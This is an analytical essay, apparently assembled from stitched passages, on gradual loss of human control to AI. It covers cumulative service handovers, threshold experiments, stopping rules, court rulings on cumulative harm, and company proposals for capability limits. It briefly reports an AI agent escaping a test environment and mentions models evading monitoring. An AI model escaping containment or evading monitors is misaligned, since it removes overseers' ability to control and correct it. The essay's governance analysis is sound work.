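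Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a regional crisis can become global. Interconnection is a good reason to expect crises to spread, but a weaker reason to expect them to last, because connected countries can also send each other food, engineers and vaccines.

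Her harms differ from most of the council's transfers, which brought real benefits, but the same arithmetic applies to a town's ability to recover. Suppose the town has 60 services, and each one it still runs gives it an independent 5% chance of being able to rebuild the others if the AI system fails. If it runs all 60, its chance of being able to recover is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

| Services handed over | Chance of recovery | Drop caused by the latest handover |
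|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.2% | 0.2 points |
| 30 | 78.5% | 1.1 points |
| 59 | 5.0% | 4.8 points |
| 60 | 0% | 5.0 points |

The last handover reduces the chance of recovery about twenty times as much as the first, whichever service is last. Handing over the library lowers the chance by 5 points if it is the sixtieth service, but by only about a quarter of a point if it is the first. As with the losses from pairs of transfers among the council's hundred, a council that looks only at the library will miss this.

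*AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (2026) describes how such problems can build up in a single system that controls a city's traffic lights. As the city relies on it more, the lights respond less readily to emergency vehicles and staff put off intervening by hand. Engineers then retune the system using traffic data that the system itself has shaped. This loop does harm only when it repeats many times without anyone checking it.

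Sometimes a step could still be reversed, but doing so never seems worth the money. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions which keep moving experts from prevention to the latest crisis will eventually have too few left to rebuild from. After that, rebuilding looks like a worse use of money each year than responding to the next emergency. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach this point in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people can formally contest decisions and prevention gets a guaranteed share of attention. The simulations use assumed equations rather than records of real institutions, so these figures deserve little weight. The mechanism is more believable, because maintenance is hard to fund during a crisis.

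### Whether people would push back

The main criticism of these accounts is that they include little human resistance. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh consider only feedback that makes risks worse, and leave out feedback that would slow them down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters have demanded rules on AI through their union. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, and may be better at organising than earlier workers.

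Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while China's government keeps tight control over the technology and public debate. People in one country could therefore see what happened in another and change course, although their country might then fall behind its competitors. People who expect powerful AI may also react before it arrives, and so prevent the outcome they feared. Jedlička calls such a break in social life a "social singularity".

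Jedlička's criticism is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she asks how to tell when corrective feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. She also mentions citizens who resist surveillance, though in her example this leads to more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss using the state to correct the economy and explain how that could backfire. Both accounts include resistance, but mostly as something that fails, and Jedlička is right that neither examines when it would succeed.

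The historical cases don't settle that either. Jedlička admits that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that past societies' success at correcting themselves may partly be survivorship bias. Strikes also work only while employers need the strikers. Suppose the loop's *g* would be 1.1 without resistance, and resistance reduces it by 0.4, to 0.7. The total loss is then 3.3 units for each unit first lost. But if people's ability to resist declines along with their leverage, the reduction may shrink to 0.1 or less, and nothing then limits the loss. Resistance is therefore much more valuable early on, which is why Jedlička's point about people reacting in advance is important.

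Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer, "Not necessarily." They argue that the pressures in each part of society spread to the others, so people lose the means to respond. They add that some harms may be hard to recognise in advance, but they think people can still intervene now. Kasirzadeh worries that separate bodies, each watching its own kind of risk, will let harms accumulate unnoticed between them. She recommends a network of regulators who share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

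Both sides can expect protests, so what happens afterwards would be better evidence than the protests alone. Jedlička's view gains support if handovers provoke opposition that grows as they accumulate and wins lasting reversals, such as a government taking a service back and still running it ten years later. The other view gains support if reversals become rarer, slower and more expensive as handovers accumulate, or if a fall in wages' share of the economy leads to weaker labour laws and less spending on schools. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures including AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how well elections still influence policy.

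A quiet decade would do little to show which view is right. Jedlička allows that the gradual scenarios could come true for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them, and under the accumulative hypothesis society would also seem to cope for a time. The time people need to recover from each disruption might distinguish the two views better than the number of disruptions.

### Thresholds that nobody can locate

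People who notice the danger and want to stop in time may still fail if they don't know where the point of no return is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each for a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a total for the group and made a nonbinding pledge of their own contribution.

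Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be any number in a given range, and a computerised spinning wheel chose the number afterwards.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
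| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The theory behind the experiment explains why cooperation didn't decline smoothly. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is *R* chips wide, one more chip within it reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/*R*, which is worth €15/*R* to the buyer. This covers the cost only if *R* is below about 15.8, so the chip is worth buying when the range is 10 but not when it is 20.

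Even in the widest range, the chip is worth buying for the group as a whole. It costs €1, returns €0.50 to the ten players together, and removes a 1% chance of losing €150, which is worth another €1.50. The council that faced a hidden line on its own had good reason to stop early. When ten players share the same kind of risk, the uncertainty should still make them careful as a group, but it also makes it unprofitable for any one of them to buy a chip.

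An earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that cooperation collapsed when the location of the threshold was uncertain, but not when the damage from crossing it was. If the same holds for AI, better estimates of when a loss of agency would become irreversible will do more to help countries cooperate than better estimates of how bad it would be.

Later experiments make the result less bleak. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play ten rounds and warned some groups halfway through. A warning that placed the threshold within 10% of its expected value increased cooperation, though not reliably enough to prevent disaster, and one that placed it within 30% didn't help. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting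 climate tipping points*, by the same researchers, reports a further experiment with 750 people. Uncertainty reduced contributions when safety required about three-quarters of the players' money, but not when it required about half. So countries might cooperate despite an unknown threshold if keeping people in charge requires fairly small sacrifices.

These games are about climate change and involve small sums and few players, and they apply only partly to gradual disempowerment. The players knew that a threshold existed and what crossing it would cost, whereas people disagree about whether handovers have a point of no return. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) notes that earlier studies gave players known probabilities, which nobody has for AI. Both differences probably make cooperation harder outside the laboratory. But governments can do things the players couldn't, such as punishing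 those who don't contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which used trade restrictions to protect the ozone layer.

A more serious difference is that the players never lost the ability to respond. In the experiment with 750 people, each group of five could give up to 100 tokens in the last five rounds, however little it had given before. When a warning halfway through raised the expected threshold from 100 tokens to 150, a group that had already given 60 could still reach it. People who hand over decisions may have less to contribute by the time a warning arrives. If the players had been able to give only half as much in those rounds, the same group could have reached at most 110 tokens, which is below the new threshold's lowest possible value of 135.

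## Judging the whole series instead of each step

A town that expects to lose some of its powers has good reason to agree on a stopping rule before the first transfer, because by the time a warning comes it may be unable to act. Several kinds of rule could replace or supplement stepwise evaluation, each making the council look at something besides the state just before the latest transfer. The table applies five of them to the council with 100 matters, where the net value after *n* transfers is *n* − *n*²/50 and is highest at 25 transfers.

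| Rule | When the transfers stop | Net value then |
|---|---|---|
| Never be worse off than at the start | After 50 | 0 |
| Keep at least 80 of the 100 matters | After 20 | 12 |
| Stop at a line chosen in advance, say 30 | After 30 | 12 |
| Review every ten transfers, and stop if the last ten brought no gain | After 30 | 12 |
| Make only transfers that the council can reverse | Perhaps never | As low as −100, but the town can go back |

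### How the rules work and what they cost

A council that compares every state with a fixed baseline, the town before any transfers, can't end up worse off than it began, but it can still lose all 12.5 units it gained along the way. The comparison is most useful when small changes are hard to see. Suppose again that nobody can detect a difference of less than 3 units, so no single transfer is noticeable. A council that compares each state with the start notices a loss after 53 transfers, when the town is 3.18 units below where it began. A council that compares each state with the best one so far notices after 38 transfers, when the town is 3.38 units below its peak. Comparing with the best state works better, but it requires a good record of the town after 25 transfers, made when nobody knew that this was the peak.

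A cap on total loss doesn't require anyone to weigh gains against losses. Suppose a council must keep 80% of its starting authority and hands over 5% of what is left each time. It has 81.5% after four handovers and would have 77.4% after five, so it stops after the fourth. If a supplier splits the handovers into smaller ones, each 1% of what is left, the council can make 22 of them and still keep 80.2%. Splitting would get around a limit on the size of each handover, but it adds little to the total loss under a cap.

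The cap favours whatever comes first. If the council uses up its allowance on parking and library hours, it has no room left for a system that would save lives in the ambulance service, unless it takes back something it has already handed over. The council also has to decide what to count. It can make 20 transfers if it must keep 80% of its matters, but 44 if it must keep 80% of the townspeople's agency. The full series destroys 200 units of agency, so the second cap allows a loss of 40. After 44 transfers, the town is left with a net value of only 5.3.

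A line chosen in advance can be arbitrary and still work. A voting age saves the trouble of examining everyone, even though nobody thinks people become fit to vote overnight when they turn eighteen. The council's line only has to be roughly right, since any line from 15 to 35 leaves the town within 2 units of its best position. But nothing distinguishes the 31st transfer from the 30th, which is Horta's objection to a minimum share. The council can answer that it refuses the 31st because, if it made an exception there, it would have no better reason to refuse the 32nd. Britain and the United States both lowered their voting ages from 21 to 18 around 1970, each with one decision for everybody instead of admitting people who were nearly old enough.

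Periodic review applies Ruth's method to a whole town by comparing widely spaced points. The council's position is worth 8 units after ten transfers, 12 after 20 and 12 after 30, so a council that reviews every ten transfers would see at its third review that the last ten brought no net gain. A council that reviews only every 50 transfers would find at its first review that it was back where it started. Reviews work better if the contracts expire unless the council votes to renew them, because inaction then returns powers to the town. Reviews take time, though, and the reviewers may have got used to the new arrangements. If the AI system also prepares the figures for the review, the council is relying on the system to report on itself.

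The council can test whether a transfer is reversible by taking the service back and running it for a month. This exposes lost passwords and forgotten skills that reading the cancellation clause would not. Partly because of worries about attacks on GPS, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, after a gap of about a decade, which was possible because there were still people who knew how to do it.

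Testing services one at a time repeats the original mistake of judging each step alone. Suppose the council's remaining staff can run any five services at once. Each of 60 services will pass its own test, but the council could never take back more than five together. It needs to test services in large groups, which means keeping more staff. If keeping the spare staff reduces the town's gain by 0.3 units per transfer, the best stopping point falls from 25 transfers to 17 or 18, and the most the town can gain falls from 12.5 units to about 6.1. That is a large sacrifice for the option of going back, and a town that is confident about the system's operator might reasonably keep fewer spare staff.

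### Objections to binding the council

People will disagree about the baseline. A company may want to measure from the year after its largest contract, while a nostalgic resident may prefer 1930, when the council ran its own gasworks but had hardly any women members. Even a flawed state can serve as the baseline if people described it carefully before they knew whom the comparison would favour. The council can also use several baselines. If the town is worse off than in all of them, nobody has to choose between them.

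Any cap may also make the town forgo useful transfers. In the original example, a cap of 20 reduces the net value by only half a unit. But if each transfer gained 3 units instead of 1, the best stopping point would be 75, with a net value of 112.5, and a council that stopped at 20 would have only 52. A strict limit therefore protects the town at little loss if AI turns out to be moderately useful, but at a large loss if it turns out to be enormously useful.

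Another concern is that people will move any line once they reach it. The US debt limit supports this, since Congress has raised, extended or redefined it at least 78 times since 1960, by the Treasury's count. This is probably because the government reaches the limit only after Congress has approved the spending, when holding the line would mean failing to pay the country's bills. A council will face the same choice if it draws its line at a point where it has already dismissed the staff who could do the work, so it should draw the line earlier, while stopping is still easy.

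The most principled objection is that a line lets a past majority rule a later one. Residents who never voted for the cap may want the 21st transfer, and it seems undemocratic to refuse them. But the transfer could also bind later residents, and much more tightly than the cap does if nobody can reverse it. A slow procedure for moving the line respects both current and later residents. Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution only by passing the same text twice, with a general election in between. Under a similar rule, the council could still move its line, but not at the same meeting where it first wanted to cross it.

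### What happened when courts judged a series

In 1899 the Canadian government signed Treaty 8 with Indigenous peoples, promising that they could go on hunting, trapping and fishing as before. The Blueberry River First Nations joined the next year. British Columbia later licensed wells, roads and logging across their territory, one project at a time, and in 2015 Blueberry River sued. That year a judge refused to halt 15 timber licences, partly because he thought a project-by-project approach was wrong for so large a dispute. In 2017 the court refused a broader request to halt development generally, because of the economic harm it would cause.

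The Blueberry River First Nations won *Yahey v. British Columbia* in 2021. The court found that the province had allowed so much development that too little suitable land remained for them to exercise their rights meaningfully. It did not have to identify which well or road had taken development too far. It barred the province from approving more activity that would add to the breach, but delayed the order so that the two sides could negotiate. Their 2023 agreement limits new disturbance by oil and gas companies to 750 hectares a year and pays for restoring damaged land. An annual limit alone would let the total keep growing, so limiting the total depends largely on the restoration.

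From 1978, apart from a break between 2020 and 2022, American environmental regulations required federal agencies to consider "individually minor but collectively significant actions" and barred them from avoiding scrutiny by breaking a project into parts. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Forest Service had approved a logging road in Idaho and planned to assess the timber sales later. An appeals court ordered it to assess them together, because the road would make the Service more likely to approve sales it might otherwise have rejected. Once the government had paid for the road, selling timber was the main way to recover the money.

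In 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew those regulations. That May the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. A lower court had faulted the regulator for not examining the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that the regulator didn't have to study the effects of separate projects and that judges should usually defer to agencies about which effects to study. Agencies may still assess cumulative effects, but courts are now less likely to require it. Even before 2025, the law only required agencies to study the harm, and an agency that had studied it properly could still approve the project.

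International investment law also covers whole series of measures, as *creeping expropriation*. A government can make a foreign company's property worthless without ever seizing it, by suspending its licence, reopening its contract and changing its fees. In *Siemens v. Argentina* (2007), about a contract for identity cards and border controls, the tribunal compared the last such measure to the straw that breaks the camel's back, and said the earlier straws were part of what broke it even if they may have had no perceptible effect. It awarded Siemens about $217 million, which the company gave up in 2009 after admissions about bribery connected with the same contract. The UN's International Law Commission had adopted a similar principle in 2001. When a state's acts are wrongful only in combination, the breach occurs with the act that completes the set but counts as having begun with the first.

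This is a sensible answer to the sorites paradox. The tribunal can act without claiming that the last measure was worse than the others, and the state can't keep the benefit of the earlier ones. But the remedy is money, which can make up for a company's lost profits but would do little for a town that wanted to govern itself. A state that stops one measure short of expropriation may also owe nothing under this rule, however much damage it has done.

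The closest political parallel is democratic decline. *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* (2018), by the law professors Aziz Huq and Tom Ginsburg, distinguishes sudden collapse, such as a coup, from *constitutional retrogression*, the gradual and simultaneous erosion of competitive elections, free speech and association, and the rule of law. Huq and Ginsburg think sudden collapse has become less common and retrogression more common. The individual measures are often lawful, and many have respectable counterparts abroad. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele called Hungary under Viktor Orbán a "Frankenstate" because its government had assembled the system from parts that worked well in other democracies.

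One of those parts was the Hungarian parliament's decision in 2011 to lower the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed many of the most senior judges within a year. The European Commission challenged the change as age discrimination, and the EU's Court of Justice agreed in November 2012. By then the government had filled many of the posts, and few of the judges got their old positions back. The court ruled correctly on the discrimination claim, but nobody had asked it to consider the combined effect of the new retirement age, constitution, media law and electoral system.

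Colombia's Constitutional Court judged the combined effect of successive presidential terms. In 2005 it allowed President Álvaro Uribe to run for a second term, but in February 2010 it stopped a referendum that would have let him run for a third. The court found irregularities in how the proposal had been passed. It also reasoned that after twelve years one president would have influenced the choice of most of the officials who were supposed to check him, so it treated a third term as different in kind from a second. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office. Huq and Ginsburg count the case as one of democracy's near misses.

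These few well-known cases can't give a success rate. But the courts that judged a whole series had a written text to compare it with, such as a treaty or a constitution, and were not controlled by the people taking the steps. None of them needed to know exactly where the boundary was. The Colombian court ruled in time to prevent the loss, but the Canadian court ruled after more than a century of development, and the ruling against Hungary came after most of the judges had already gone.

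### Measuring how much influence people have left

Someone has to measure how much say people had before they began handing decisions to AI systems, since no treaty records it. Economic statistics are not an adequate measure, because people's incomes can rise while their influence falls.

Kulveit and colleagues propose separate measures for the economy, culture and the state. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would estimate what share of the most widely consumed material AI systems create and how common close relationships between people and AI systems become. For the state, they would track the use of AI in courts, policymaking and the security services, as well as the complexity of legislation, because people need to understand laws to control them.

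Some of these quantities are much easier to measure than others. A bank can count payments that no employee approved. It is harder to count "decisions made by AI" when a manager signs whatever the system recommends, and companies will have a reason to report the signature as a human decision. These metrics also measure how much AI is used, which isn't always a loss of human control. A court that uses AI to transcribe hearings has given up less control than one that uses it to set bail.

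Combining the measures into one index could also hide the complete loss of an important power. Suppose a country scores people's influence in ten areas, each starting at 100, and requires the average to stay above 80. If people keep 95% of their influence in nine areas and lose all of it over the armed forces, the average is 85.5 and the country passes. The cap would have to apply to each important power separately.

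Governments could start recording these figures now and debate a limit over the next few years. The records would be worth keeping even if governments never agreed on one. If nobody records how many decisions people made in 2026, later governments will have to reconstruct the baseline from memory.

### Red lines

Some campaigners prefer prohibitions, which don't require an index. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on robustly enforced bans on certain uses and behaviours of AI, such as giving AI systems command of nuclear weapons.

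A month before that deadline, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still asking other governments to draw such a line. He told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that nations must urgently rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). American companies had signed an accord with President Trump in the autumn, but *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) describes it as "morally binding" and reports that speakers at a Berkeley conference on AI did not consider it enough.

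A red line around nuclear command would be valuable because it protects a power that people could lose in one step, with serious consequences. It would do little about the council's hundred transfers, because nobody lists parking, permits or school meals as forbidden uses. A society could hand over almost everything without crossing a line of this kind. Burnham's principle is broad enough to cover the whole series, but "control" is vague, so each transfer could seem compatible with it.

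### Whether a moving limit can stop anything

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different sort of limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that AI should increase people's power, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, quotes their two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and passing each capability threshold should require showing that sufficient safeguards are in place.

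According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They reported that after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, putting itself at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause shows that the company can stop, though it was responding to an accident rather than to a limit chosen in advance.

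They suggest *perplexity* as a common measure. It scores how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it the week before and published the company's figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one such measure. He quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers it to limits on computing power. Much recent progress comes from using computers more efficiently, which a limit on computing power would miss.

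Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that *pretraining loss*, which is perplexity in another form, has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It describes a model after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, and doesn't reflect anything from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

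The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Kaplan also thinks companies could make the loss look worse at almost no cost without weakening the model. A limit on the first stage of training would also encourage companies to put more into the second, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

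The council also had to decide what to count, but the consequences here are more serious. A cap on matters stops the town at a different point than a cap on agency would, but it still slows the loss of agency. A cap on pretraining loss, by contrast, might lead companies to build equally capable models by a more dangerous route. Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as a measure and add overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

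Better measures would still leave open whether the proposal judges the whole series or only each step. The proposal does set a limit, because a company that must demonstrate safety before going further has to stop when nobody knows whether the next step is safe, while a company that may proceed until somebody demonstrates danger can continue. Downes's description of it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits is therefore too harsh as it stands. But both companies are still judging one step at a time. If each threshold requires only "sufficient" safeguards, and companies decide afresh what is sufficient whenever they reach one, then the proposal is stepwise evaluation with a stricter test.

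If a limit is defined "relative to people", the baseline could also rise over time. Suppose the limit allows AI systems to be twice as capable as people, and that people's abilities include what they can do with AI tools. If each generation of tools makes people 50% more capable, then after four generations the limit is about ten times what people can do today (2 × 1.5⁴ ≈ 10.1), even though no system was ever allowed to be more than twice as capable as its users. A limit relative to what people can do *unaided* would not rise this way, but it would also block systems that people with good tools could supervise well.

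A limit can move and still be a stopping line if the condition for moving it stays the same and people could fail to meet it. The council could decide to make no more than 20 transfers until it has taken back ten services together and run them for a month. If it succeeds, it may go to 30, and then it must pass the same test with 15. A council that has lost the ability to take its services back could never raise the limit again. Altman and Brockman's first threshold comes close to this. If people had to be able to monitor the models at *every* later threshold, by a standard written down now, progress would stop wherever monitoring failed. It would also have to be possible to tighten the limit, since a monitoring method that works this year may fail on next year's models.

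In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes slowing AI capability improvements so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The extra time could be very useful if it goes into better monitoring or a stopping rule, but a speed limit doesn't set a stopping point. The council that handed over 5% of its remaining authority every year kept a steady pace, and its authority still kept shrinking.

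Both proposals depend on who gets to move the limit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. In *our principles*, OpenAI promises to be transparent about when and why its operating principles change, and says it can imagine periods when it has to trade off some empowerment. Openness about changes is better than secrecy, but the courts that successfully judged a series of steps were independent of the people taking them, and no comparable body exists here. Newton observes that no single company or country could impose a cap on intelligence, and that the means to enforce one don't exist yet.

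Even a well-enforced limit on capability would do little to solve the council's problem. Software doesn't have to be superintelligent to set parking charges, schedule buses and check building permits. The town could make all hundred transfers to software well below any threshold that Altman, Brockman or Kaplan has in mind. Only a limit on the transfers themselves would prevent that.
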